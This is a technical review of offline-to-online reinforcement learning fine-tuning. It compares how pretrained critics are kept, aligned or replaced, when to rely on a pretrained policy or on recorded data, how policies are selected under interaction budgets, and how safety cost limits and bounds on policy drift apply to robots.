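Luo, Xie and colleagues describe the effect of alignment on the policy as minimal. That holds for most datasets, but the policy's score fell by 13 points on HalfCheetah medium-expert and by 9 on Hopper medium-replay before the agent took any online steps. An operator should therefore test the aligned policy rather than assume it still performs like the pretrained one.

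The ablations support the diagnosis. When TD3 was fine-tuned without any of the steps, performance dropped severely. Alignment prevented the early drop, and the constraint was needed for stability later. An aligned critic also kept training stable in the experiment where re-evaluated critics had ruined the policy. O2TD3 did not make up for weak pretraining, though. In the smallest AntMaze layout with varied starts and goals, its score rose only from 38.4 to 52.2, and Luo, Xie and colleagues left out the larger mazes for O2TD3 because TD3+BC learns almost nothing there.

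Yu and Zhang's method did less well when other groups ran it. Luo, Xie and colleagues measured a total gain of 150 points over 12 datasets, compared with 226 for their own SAC version. Shin and colleagues found it slightly worse than plain TD3 on nine locomotion datasets (738.5 against 752.4 in total), and it scored zero in every medium and large maze. Tuning may partly explain the zeros, since Luo, Xie and colleagues note that Yu and Zhang's paper gives no settings for these mazes.

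Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who measured how far pretrained critics over- and underestimate, keep the critic but change how it learns online. Shin and colleagues report that the method perturbs the value updates to smooth the estimates, and updates the critic more often. The perturbation resembles TD3's target smoothing. The extra updates let the critic learn more from each new transition before the policy changes much, but training then requires considerably more computation.

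Critics that predict unsafe events instead of reward can also become misaligned with the actor, and some methods for fine-tuning under a cost limit realign them.

### Adding a second critic

Online Pre-Training keeps the pretrained critic and trains a new one alongside it. The pretrained critic has learned from the recorded data, and the new one learns to adapt to the data the agent collects online. Shin and colleagues built the method on TD3 and on SPOT, an algorithm related to TD3+BC that replaces the behaviour-cloning penalty with one based on a learned model of the recorded actions.

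After a million offline updates, the pretrained policy acts for 25,000 steps without changing. The new critic then receives 50,000 updates while the actor and the old critic stay frozen. Each update minimises

L_off(ψ) + L_on(ψ − η∇L_off(ψ))

Here ψ stands for the new critic's weights, η is a step size, and the two losses are the squared errors on recorded and new transitions. The second term measures how well the weights fit the new data after a trial step that would improve the critic on recorded data. This favours weights from which learning on old data also helps with new data. If the two losses were simply added, their gradients could conflict.

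Once fine-tuning starts, both critics keep learning and the actor maximises

(1 − κ)Q_old(s, π(s)) + κQ_new(s, π(s))

In AntMaze, κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the actor relies mostly on the old critic at first and mostly on the new one later. With random datasets, the actor relies mostly on the new critic from the start, because the policy's behaviour already differs from the data. Balanced replay selects the training samples.

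Shin and colleagues report that after 300,000 online steps, fine-tuning with the new critic scored an average of 30% higher than fine-tuning the same base algorithm without it. They don't state how they averaged, but readers can check the figure against their totals.

| Tasks | Base algorithm | Total without | Total with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion datasets | TD3 | 752.4 | 939.1 | 25% |
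| 6 AntMaze datasets | SPOT | 465.7 | 565.3 | 21% |
| 4 robot-hand datasets | SPOT | 200.2 | 309.1 | 54% |

Pooling all 19 datasets gives a gain of 28%, and averaging the three percentages gives 34%. For TD3, nearly half of the gain comes from Walker2d random, where plain TD3 failed to learn. Without that dataset, the gain is 13%. The lead over the best competing method, Lee and colleagues' ensemble, is also smaller than the headline number. The ensemble reached 860.9 on the locomotion tasks, so the lead there is 9%.

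The ablations are more informative than the average, because they separate the two critics. In the larger AntMaze layouts, neither critic was good enough alone:

| Critic that guides the actor | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| Old only (κ = 0) | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| New only (κ = 1) | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Equal weights throughout | 59.2 | 75.4 |
| Gradual shift from old to new | 78.2 | 90.6 |

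The two datasets differ in how starts and goals were chosen. The results are averages over five seeds, and the intervals for a single critic are wide, about 16 to 21 points either way. Still, the gradual shift beat both single critics by a clear margin. Stopping the shift at 0.7 or 0.8 worked about as well as stopping at 0.9.

The new critic also needed proper training before use. Starting it from random weights at the start of fine-tuning lowered the locomotion total from 933.9 to 843.1, and training it on new data alone gave 882.0. In the large maze with "play" data, both alternatives nearly or completely failed, with scores of 1.0 and 0.0. So did a new critic trained on both kinds of data by simply adding the two losses, without the trial step in the objective, which shows that this step was essential there.

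Balanced replay explains only some of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues sampled uniformly from the online data instead, the locomotion total was still 901.3.

### Starting with a fresh critic

Li, Zhang and colleagues leave the critic out of pretraining. They train the actor by imitation alone, then create a critic with random weights and warm it up on the recorded data before the agent begins to act. The warm-up usually lasts 10,000 updates, compared with the million offline updates a critic gets in the usual procedure.

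They tested this on four algorithms with flow policies, none of them TD3. QC samples 16 to 64 candidate actions from an imitation policy, depending on the task, and executes the one with the highest critic estimate. QCFQL trains an actor to raise the critic's estimate while a penalty keeps it near the imitation policy. Both plan five actions at a time. The other two are FQL and a second variant of QCFQL. The table shows success rates, in percent, averaged over the five tasks in each family of OGBench, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

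| Task family | QC, pretrained critic | QC, fresh critic | QCFQL, pretrained critic | QCFQL, fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 69 → 98 | 77 → 99 | 19 → 100 | 2 → 100 |
| Three cubes | 6 → 62 | 7 → 70 | 5 → 58 | 1 → 80 |
| Four cubes | 5 → 73 | 4 → 72 | 2 → 73 | 0 → 80 |
| Button puzzle | 26 → 40 | 15 → 66 | 23 → 47 | 6 → 54 |
| Drawers, windows and other objects | 81 → 100 | 67 → 100 | 84 → 100 | 8 → 100 |

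The second number in each cell is probably the best rate during training rather than the final rate. It is never lower than the first number in any individual result, and for FQL on the puzzle the listed rates average 54%, while the final rate reported in the text is below 40%. The figures therefore don't show whether performance collapsed during training.

QC provides the fairest test of the critic, because its actor learns by imitation in both versions. The fresh critic did clearly better on the puzzle and somewhat better with three cubes, but made little difference elsewhere. For QCFQL, the procedure also changes the actor, which loses the critic's guidance during pretraining and so starts online training with lower scores. On the tasks with drawers and windows, the version with a fresh critic began with a success rate of 8%, compared with 84% for the ordinary version. Both eventually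 reached 100%, but on a real machine the version with a fresh critic would fail far more often along the way.

On three tasks from Robomimic, another manipulation benchmark, the fresh critic brought no consistent gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that discarding the old critic helps most when its estimates are badly mismatched with the online policy, but they cannot yet predict when this will happen. They attribute the mismatch to pessimism, which arises because OGBench's data contain few successes and the low returns spread backwards through the estimates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem, overestimation, in TD3+BC's critics. A 16-state example by Li, Zhang and colleagues also favours a fresh critic, but they deliberately gave it recorded data that mostly lead to a bad ending.

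Dong and colleagues hold the pretrained policy fixed and change only the critic's starting weights, which isolates the critic's effect more cleanly. Their main algorithm, EXPO, samples actions from an imitation policy, adds edited versions of them and executes the one the critic scores highest. On six manipulation tasks with three seeds each, a pretrained critic gave little or no advantage and slowed learning on several tasks. Any early advantage later disappeared. The result also held with 20 updates per online step instead of one, both for EXPO and for RLPD, which trains on recorded and new data together.

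To find out why, they measured how often a critic assigns a higher value to a fully trained agent's action than to the imitation policy's action. Even when the imitation policy succeeded almost every time, its critic ranked these actions somewhat differently from critics trained online. Three methods of maximising value offline did not remove this difference.

The pretrained critic hardly distinguished between actions in the same state. Dong and colleagues used 10 to 100 expert demonstrations per task, and those from Robomimic were all successful. A critic trained on them may learn that the robot is close to success in a given state without learning which action would make it fail, and the actor needs to know that.

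Their remedy is to train several policies on the same demonstrations, let each of them act, and add the recorded episodes to the buffer. Because the policies differ slightly, the critic sees different actions in similar states. With the total number of recorded episodes held fixed, using more policies generally gave better results, and five worked best. Performance was on average 1.26 times that of fine-tuning with an ordinary pretrained critic. The extra data came from 20 to 200 episodes per task, of which 10% to 30% were failures. A physical robot would have to go through such failures to collect this data.

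### What the actor does while the critic is wrong

A fresh critic is useless at first, so the actor has to be kept from following it. Shin and colleagues do this by freezing the actor for the first 25,000 steps. The robot acts as well as it did after pretraining, and the only immediate drawback is that the policy does not improve during this period, which lasts about 21 minutes at 20 steps a second. Halving the freeze lowered the final locomotion total from 933.9 to 892.0, while doubling it raised the total only to 940.5. Warm-Start RL also begins by collecting data with an unchanged policy, but it keeps the pretrained critic.

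In the torque example, what the critic learns during such a pause depends on whether the robot explores. If the robot always chooses 0.25, the critic learns the value of that torque but not the slope. With exploration noise, the robot also tries torques such as 0.15, worth 0.98, and 0.35, worth 0.88. The critic can then learn that less torque is better, and when the actor resumes, its first updates lower the torque towards 0. What happens at the motor's limit remains unknown, which is one reason to include the recorded data as well and to keep the actor's first updates small.

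Li, Zhang and colleagues found, however, that the actor should also be updated during the warm-up. For the three algorithms in which the critic's gradient can reach the actor, using that gradient to update the actor generally improved later performance. When the actor only imitated, longer warm-ups made the results worse. This conflicts with Shin and colleagues' design less than it seems to. Li, Zhang and colleagues' warm-up uses only recorded data, so updating the actor puts no robot at risk. Their actor has also learned only to imitate mediocre data, and the longer a critic evaluates it, the more thoroughly the critic learns the value of mediocre behaviour. The actor that Shin and colleagues freeze has already improved on its data through TD3+BC or SPOT.

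### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Algorithms | Recorded data | Limit on the actor online | Critic that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xie and colleagues | TD3, SAC, PPO | D4RL, mediocre to expert | Penalty on distance from the best earlier policy | Aligned with the actor |
| Shin and colleagues | Mainly TD3 and SPOT | D4RL, random to mediocre, and mazes | None for TD3, a penalty for SPOT | Old and new together |
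| Dong and colleagues | EXPO, RLPD | 10 to 100 demonstrations | For EXPO, edits of at most 0.1 | Fresh, with data from several policies |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | FQL, QC and two variants | Large sets of mixed quality, and demonstrations | Imitation penalty or choice among imitated actions | Fresh, after a short warm-up |

The limit on the actor is probably the most important difference for anyone using TD3. If EXPO's critic is random, the robot chooses more or less at random among plausible actions, each edited only slightly, so it performs roughly like the imitation policy until the critic improves. Plain TD3 doesn't restrict its actor this way, so a bad critic can push the actions to the motor's limit.

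Luo, Xie and colleagues re-evaluated their critic by training it on recorded data under the online rule, which made it much like a new critic after a warm-up. When TD3 training followed without alignment, performance fell sharply. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warmed up their critics on recorded data, and their agents learned well, but their actors remained tied to imitated behaviour. The tasks and data also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

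The choice also depends on whether the recorded data is still available. Dong et al. and Li, Zhang et al. put the data in the replay buffer, so a new critic can quickly learn what the old one had learned. If the team had to delete the data, discarding the critic would permanently lose that information.

None of the four studies reports a controlled TD3 test that compares keeping, aligning and replacing the critic for the same pretrained actor and records the whole learning curve. The closest result is Shin and colleagues' AntMaze ablation with SPOT, where an actor guided only by the new critic did no better in the large mazes than one guided only by the old critic.

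## Relying on the pretrained policy or on the offline data

A team that replaces only the pretrained critic still has the pretrained actor, whereas RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data) discards both networks and keeps only the recorded data. Warm-Start RL discards the data instead and keeps both networks. Each of these two methods beats the other by a wide margin on some tasks.

### What each procedure does

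Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, introduced Warm-Start RL, which runs as follows.

1. The algorithm loads the pretrained actor and critics. They usually come from CalQL, a version of CQL that adjusts the scale of its value estimates to suit later fine-tuning.
2. The pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing, and its transitions go into an empty replay buffer.
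3. SAC then trains both networks with four updates per step and none of the offline algorithm's pessimism. An ensemble of ten critics and layer normalisation counter the overestimation that such frequent updates encourage.

RLPD has no offline stage. It creates an actor and critics with random weights, so a robot trained this way starts out moving at random. The recorded data stays in a separate buffer, which supplies half of every training batch, and the other half comes from the agent's new transitions. Li and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to pretraining an agent and then resetting all its weights.

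Zhou and colleagues added the warm-up because fine-tuning without recorded data failed. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm performs several tasks, agents pretrained with CQL and IQL dropped to a success rate of almost zero and never recovered. A CalQL agent recovered but had trouble exceeding its pretrained score. When Zhou and colleagues varied the share of recorded data in each batch from 0 to 25%, the critic's errors on the recorded data grew as the share shrank, while its errors on the new data stayed small.

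They explain the failure as a downward spiral. The first online transitions lead to states where the policy takes actions that are not in the offline data. The pessimism of CQL and CalQL makes the targets for these transitions too low, and bootstrapping spreads the low values. By the time the critic recovers, the actor has lost its good behaviour. This explanation may not apply to TD3+BC, whose critics usually overestimate values.

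Zhou and colleagues also argue that keeping the offline data slows later learning, because in three environments RLPD, starting from scratch, outperformed CalQL fine-tuning with the data retained. But RLPD trains on the offline data too, so the data alone can't be the cause. CalQL's continuing pessimism seems more likely.

### Why each wins on some tasks

Li and colleagues compared the two procedures on two tasks with very different starting points. Warm-Start RL did much better on a large AntMaze layout, while RLPD did much better on a task in which a robot hand moves an object to a target. In the maze, about 10% of the recorded runs reach the goal, while a policy pretrained on them with CalQL reaches it 25% of the time. RLPD discards this pretrained policy and so loses the improvement over the recorded runs.

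The robot hand data consist of 36 successful demonstrations, but the CalQL policy succeeds only 1% of the time. If an episode lasts 200 steps, the warm-up covers 25 episodes, and there is a 78% chance that none of them succeeds. In that case, the buffer contains no rewards, so the critic cannot learn from it which actions lead to reward. RLPD trains on the successful demonstrations from its first update.

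### The three regimes

Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a rule, which they tested in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the pretrained policy's average return with the average return of the recorded runs:

- **Superior:** the policy scores higher than the data, so fine-tuning should preserve the policy.
- **Comparable:** the two are about equal, so either choice should work.
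- **Inferior:** the policy scores lower than the data, so fine-tuning should keep using the data.

A statistical test with a margin of 5 points on the normalised scale decides which regime applies.

The study covers 21 datasets and three pretraining methods, which gives 63 settings. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CalQL agents with SAC. They used TD3 for agents pretrained with ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with a second penalty, and for agents pretrained by plain imitation. Imitation produces no critic, so they then trained one on the recorded data to evaluate the imitation policy.

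Six fine-tuning methods ran in each setting with ten seeds, for 500,000 steps per run and one update per step. This made 3,780 runs in total, according to the companion article *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*.

| Method | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Plain SAC or TD3 on new data | Nothing beyond the starting weights |
| Warm-up of 5,000 steps | The policy |
| Offline regularisation on new data | The policy |
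| Half of each batch from the recorded data | The data |
| Half of each batch from the recorded data, all weights reset | The data |
| Recorded data and offline regularisation together | Both |

Offline regularisation keeps the constraints used in pretraining, such as CalQL's pessimism or ReBRAC's penalties, during fine-tuning. In each setting, Li and colleagues compared the better of the two policy-preserving methods with the better of the two data-preserving methods, usually by their scores over the last 50,000 steps.

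| Better after fine-tuning | Superior | Comparable | Inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Preserving the data | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings (71%), and its prediction was the opposite of the result in three. Li and colleagues report the same counts in the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Always preserving the policy would have been the better choice in 27 settings and the worse one in 25, so comparing returns adds a lot of information.

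The predictions are less reliable in the comparable regime, where Li and colleagues expected no difference but found a significant one in six of eight settings. They call the gaps minor because most were under 10 points, though they treat a gap of 5 points as meaningful when they assign the regimes. When they widened that margin to 10 points, 23 settings counted as comparable, and the choice still made a significant difference in 18 of them. When the policy and the data have similar returns, a team therefore can't tell from the returns which to rely on and may have to try both.

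The test also makes the rule look better than it would in practice, because Li and colleagues picked the better method of each pair after seeing the results. A team using the rule has to choose between a warm-up and regularisation in advance.

Return did better than the other measures they tried. A rule based on the critic's value estimates was right in only 51% of settings and pointed the wrong way in 19 of 63, which fits the earlier evidence that pretrained critics estimate the value of their own policies poorly. For tasks that reward only success, they also tried measuring partial progress, such as distance to the goal. The main text gives this measure's accuracy as 65%, but the appendix gives 59%, which matches its counts (16 of 27). Return reached 78% on the same tasks.

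### The settings that used TD3

TD3 did the fine-tuning in 42 of the 63 settings, of which 18 were superior, 7 comparable and 17 inferior. Li and colleagues show these results as learning curves and don't count the rule's correct predictions for TD3 separately, but the totals imply that its accuracy for TD3 was between 57% and 88%. If all 18 misses involved TD3, the rule was right in 24 of the 42 settings. It was right in at most 37, because six misses were in the comparable regime and SAC had only one setting there, so at least five of those misses involved TD3.

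The starting scores show that the regime depends on the pretraining method as well as on the task:

| Dataset | Average in the data | ReBRAC policy | Imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.3 | 101.0 (superior) | 56.3 (inferior) |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 84.5 (superior) | 50.7 (inferior) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 96.5 (superior) | 39.8 (superior) |
| AntMaze large, "diverse" | 10.6 | 39.9 (superior) | 0.0 (inferior) |
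| Robot hand moving an object | 100.0 | 0.0 (inferior) | 0.0 (inferior) |

ReBRAC did well on the running robots, where all but one of its settings were in the superior regime. It failed on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, all six of which were in the inferior regime. A team that pretrains a walking robot with TD3+BC or ReBRAC will probably be in the superior regime, while a team with a few good demonstrations of a hard manipulation task will probably be in the inferior one.

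### What stability costs

Performance can still collapse when the regime is identified correctly, because the rule predicts only which method scores higher at the end. How far the score falls depends more on how strongly the method restrains the agent. The next table gives averages for the superior regime in normalised points. The worst drop is the stability measure without its minus sign, and improvement is the best score minus the baseline, which here is normally the pretrained policy's score.

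| Method | Worst drop, 50,000 steps | Improvement, 50,000 steps | Worst drop, 500,000 steps | Improvement, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.2 | 17.2 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| Warm-up | 32.8 | 17.3 | 39.4 | 47.1 |
| Offline regularisation | 16.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 31.9 |
| Recorded data | 29.3 | 15.5 | 37.6 | 42.1 |
| Recorded data, weights reset | 61.5 | −3.4 | 61.5 | 39.6 |
| Recorded data and offline regularisation | 7.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 27.0 |

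Over 500,000 steps, combining the recorded data with offline regularisation cuts the average worst drop from 39.9 to 12.4 points, but it also cuts improvement from 43.3 to 27.0. Over 50,000 steps, it cuts the drop by 28 points and improvement by only 4, because a short run gives an unrestrained agent little time to improve more than a restrained one. A team with limited robot time therefore has little reason to remove the restraints.

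The averages pool TD3 with SAC. The standard deviation of the 12.4-point drop is 21.3 points, so even with the most cautious method, performance fell sharply in some settings. Improvement is measured at the best point of a run, even if the agent later got worse.

The warm-up gave the best long-run improvement and beat offline regularisation in 27 of the 32 superior settings. Regularisation did better only where the pretrained policy was already close to optimal. But the warm-up hardly reduced the worst drop, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that it prevents catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues tested the warm-up by itself, whereas Warm-Start RL also uses ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step, which may provide much of its stability. Zhou and colleagues also accept that an early drop may be unavoidable, and aim mainly for quick recovery.

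In the inferior regime, the best method depends on the length of the run. After 50,000 steps, every method's best score was at least 37 points below the data's average, and combining recorded data with regularisation came closest. After 500,000 steps, the agents with reset weights were ahead, at 10.1 points above the average. Agents that used the recorded data without a reset were 2.3 points above it, and those with regularisation but no recorded data were 38.8 points below.

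Resetting the weights outperformed keeping them in only 13 of the 23 inferior settings, so it is not a safe default. *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* notes that even a poor policy can help an agent explore a long task with rare rewards. A policy that never completes the task may still bring the hand to the object, which random movements seldom do.

Li and colleagues also tracked the critics of CalQL agents after a warm-up. In an inferior setting, the squared error on the recorded data rose above 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps, and the value estimates diverged. In a superior setting, the error peaked near 100, and the estimates on the recorded data did not diverge. Mixing in recorded data kept the critic accurate on those data but made it fit the new data less well.

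### High-return data with poor coverage

A dataset's average return does not measure how much of the task the data cover. The robot-hand and kitchen datasets cover little of it, since some contain only 19 to 82 runs, all successful. Preserving the data still worked in most inferior settings, probably because the agent experienced failures of its own during half a million simulated steps.

A harder case arises when the data miss part of the task. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup that may stand anywhere on a table, and every demonstration succeeds but has the cup on the left. The data then have a 100% success rate, while the pretrained policy succeeds 90% of the time on the left and 30% on the right, or 60% overall. Under the rule, this is the inferior regime, which calls for relying on the data and perhaps resetting the policy's weights. But the data contain no runs with the cup on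 the right, so a reset would erase the only skill the team has there. Replaying the demonstrations without resetting the weights would be a better choice.

The comparison is misleading because the two averages cover different starting positions. Measured separately, the data score higher on the left (100 against 90), and only the policy is available on the right. Zhang and Yang's *TRACER* proposes an algorithm that makes this choice region by region. It gives each combination of time, state and action its own trust weight. The weight depends on how well the recorded data cover that combination and how much the recorded rewards and transitions differ from new ones. The algorithm's guarantees apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table, which rules out a robot with 17 continuous state variables.

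Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may be a secondary factor. Their recorded data also came from the same environment as the fine-tuning task. If a motor has worn or the floor has changed since the recording, the actions in old high-return runs may no longer work.

Song and colleagues argue that mixing offline and online data in any fixed ratio, including half and half, makes it hard to achieve both early stability and high final performance.

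### The cost of measuring return

The rule requires the average return of both the data and the policy. The data's average is easy to compute if the log records rewards and complete runs. Estimating the policy's average requires running the policy, and small samples are unreliable. If a policy succeeds about half the time, estimating its success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 380 episodes. A few episodes are enough when the difference is large, as with the robot hand, where the success rates are 1% and 100%.

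Return also doesn't measure harm that the reward omits. For example, a cautious operator may have recorded slow runs without collisions, and pretraining on them may have produced a faster policy that hits obstacles. The policy has the higher return, so following the rule means preserving it and no longer relying on the data, which are the only record of how to do the job without collisions.

### Choosing which policy to fine-tune

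Teams usually pretrain several policies with different algorithms and settings, and the best one before fine-tuning may not be the best one afterwards. Trying each candidate uses up interactions that could have improved the policy eventually chosen. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) both address this problem. They share the main idea and much of their text, and are best treated as one piece of work. According to its text, the later paper extends an earlier conference paper.

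The later version starts with 16 candidates, from four algorithms with four settings each. ReBRAC is the only one of the four based on TD3. One round of fine-tuning uses 4,000 steps for training and 1,000 for evaluation, so a budget of a million steps pays for 200 rounds. Every candidate gets one round. After that, the method repeats these steps:

1. It fits a straight line through each candidate's latest scores and extends it a few rounds ahead. This gives a forecast f and an uncertainty s.
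2. It computes (v − f)/s for each candidate, where v is the best score that any candidate has reached so far.
3. It fine-tunes the candidate with the lowest result for another round.

Suppose the best score so far is 60. Candidate A has a forecast of 55 with an uncertainty of 2, and candidate B has a forecast of 40 with an uncertainty of 10. To match the best score, A would have to exceed its forecast by 2.5 times its uncertainty, and B by only 2.0 times, so B gets the next round despite its lower forecast. This is reasonable because only the best policy found counts at the end, so a bad round wastes only its steps.

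The conference version forecasts with a more elaborate time-series model. It also ranks the candidates at the start with off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recorded data without running it. Bozkurt and colleagues found that these estimates could be far off but often correlated with the true values, so they used only the ranking. The later version drops the estimates.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on nine families of simulated tasks with four seeds. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best score any candidate could have reached with the whole budget.

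| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Best pretrained candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Whole budget on one random candidate | 64.3 |
| Budget divided equally among all candidates | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

The 18-point lead is large, but Bozkurt and colleagues don't compare against what they describe as the standard procedure, which is to fine-tune the candidate with the highest estimated value. Their single-candidate baseline picks at random. Some of the lead may therefore come from avoiding bad candidates, which a simple evaluation at the start could also do.

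Active selection was weakest on Ant (53.6) and Swimmer (64.6), a three-link swimming robot. On both tasks, candidates often made no progress for a long time, and the method could use up the whole budget switching among them to look for one that improved.

The number of candidates also matters on a physical robot, because all 16 policies have to control it for 5,000 steps each before selection begins. This takes 67 minutes in total at 20 steps a second. In the maze tasks, the pretrained policies scored worse on average than random actions. The selection rule also favours candidates with erratic scores, since high uncertainty lowers their result, and it does not count the damage they do during the trials.

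## What safety means while the policy is still changing

Bozkurt and colleagues' selection method evaluates a policy by its return, as do the other fine-tuning methods discussed so far. Researchers record a second number at each step to measure damage that the reward omits.

### Costs and cost limits

This second number is the cost, *c*. In the simplest version, *c* is 1 if something unsafe happened during the step, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process is the usual setting of states, actions and rewards with one or more costs added, each with a limit *d*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the task as

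maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost.

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does one with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth. Discounting can also hide costs. Achiam and colleagues discount later costs as they do rewards, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds up the costs of an episode without discounting. Its benchmark, Safety Gym, has simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Later work often sets the limit at 25 per episode.

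A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't limit the harm done during training.

### Three safety requirements

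A team that wants fine-tuning to be "safe" may mean any of these:

- The final policy keeps its expected cost within the limit.
- The average cost per episode over the whole of training stays within the limit.
- No violation happens at any step, in training or afterwards.

Suppose fine-tuning lasts 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The robot takes 100 unsafe steps in each of the first 40 episodes and 5 in each of the other 160. The final policy is well within the limit, and the training average, (40 × 100 + 160 × 5)/200 = 24, is also within it. But the robot has taken 4,800 unsafe steps in total, and it was at four times the limit in each of the first 40 episodes.

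If the team had stopped after 100 episodes, the average would have been 43 and the run would have failed the average-cost test, even though the robot would have done less total damage. Ray and colleagues recommend this average, expressed as a cost per step, because it counts every unsafe event in training. They acknowledge that a bad start may have little effect on the average of a much longer run.

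For training in a simulator, a safe final policy is usually enough, because failures during training cause no physical damage. On a physical machine, a limit on average damage is suitable when the team can tolerate small amounts of it, such as scuffed shelves. If violations could injure people, they need to be prohibited at every step.

Setting the cost limit to zero does not by itself achieve this. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero does mean that violations practically never happen. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for this reason, but it reports costs over the latest 50 episodes of a training run of 20 million steps, and a policy can reach zero cost by the end after many earlier violations. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies the stricter requirement during online fine-tuning. When the task policy's action is too risky by its cost measure, a separate recovery policy chooses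 the action instead. However, *Failure-Aware RL* fine-tunes with PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, rather than with TD3.

Avoiding every violation also means avoiding states from which a violation is inevitable. A cart that rolls at 2 m/s towards a staircase and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If the stairs are 1 metre away, the cart has not yet done anything unsafe, but no policy can save it. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, call a state feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step. They define this with a function h(s) that is positive when state *s* violates the constraint:

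V(s) = min over policies of the largest h(s) on the path that follows

A state s is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. A limit on expected cost bounds the total number of violations but does not address feasibility at individual states.

### Return can fall without harm and rise with it

Here are two invented fine-tuning runs for a robot that earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. Collisions with shelves do not affect the reward.

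| Stage | Run A: return | Run A: collisions per episode | Run B: return | Run B: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Early in fine-tuning | 20 | 0 | 58 | 4 |
| End of fine-tuning | 55 | 0 | 75 | 11 |

In run A, the robot starts hesitating at doorways and delivers fewer parcels for a while. In run B, it learns to take corners too tightly and hits shelves. By Li and colleagues' measure, run A has a stability of −30 and run B has the best possible score, 0, so the harmless run looks more dangerous. Ray and colleagues reject definitions of safety based on return alone because they don't separate doing the task well from doing it safely.

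Their results show the same conflict in simulation. The table gives averages over 18 Safety Gym environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. TRPO is an older algorithm that, like PPO, limits each policy update. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, adds a limit on the predicted cost of each update. The two Lagrangian versions adjust a penalty on cost during training.

| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
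|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The higher an algorithm's return, the more it broke the safety rules during training. This is partly because Ray and colleagues designed environments in which the task conflicts with the safety rules. On a robot such as Hopper, return and safety agree much better because a fall ends the episode and the robot stops earning reward.

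### The argument from a tested starting policy

A team might defend fine-tuning on a real machine as follows:

1. We tested the pretrained policy and found it safe.
2. Fine-tuning starts from this policy.
3. Each update changes the policy only slightly.
4. So the policy stays safe during fine-tuning.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a slightly different policy causes at most slightly more harm. This premise fails because one different action can lead the robot into a part of the environment that the test never covered.

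Suppose the new policy would choose a different action on a fraction δ of the steps the old policy takes. Imagine both policies running side by side with the same random events. They visit the same states until their first different action. An episode of the new policy therefore contains a difference only if the old policy's path passes through a state where the two disagree. A path of T steps contains Tδ such states on average, and the probability of at least one can't exceed the average number, so

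P(at least one difference in the episode) ≤ Tδ

With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1, so every episode may contain a difference even though the two policies agree on 99.9% of steps. This happens if they disagree only at one doorway that the robot crosses once per episode. To guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain a difference, the policies would have to agree on all but one step in 100,000.

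*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) uses a similar argument with a stronger assumption. If the policies disagree with probability at most α in every state, the probability that they disagree within *t* steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. For α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is still 63%.

These figures show how little the old test guarantees about the new policy. They are not accident rates, because most differences do no harm. For TD3 the guarantee is even weaker, because an update to the actor's weights slightly changes its action in almost every state, which puts δ near 1. A team could count only differences above some tolerance, but then the two paths would no longer coincide before the first counted difference, and the simple bound would no longer apply.

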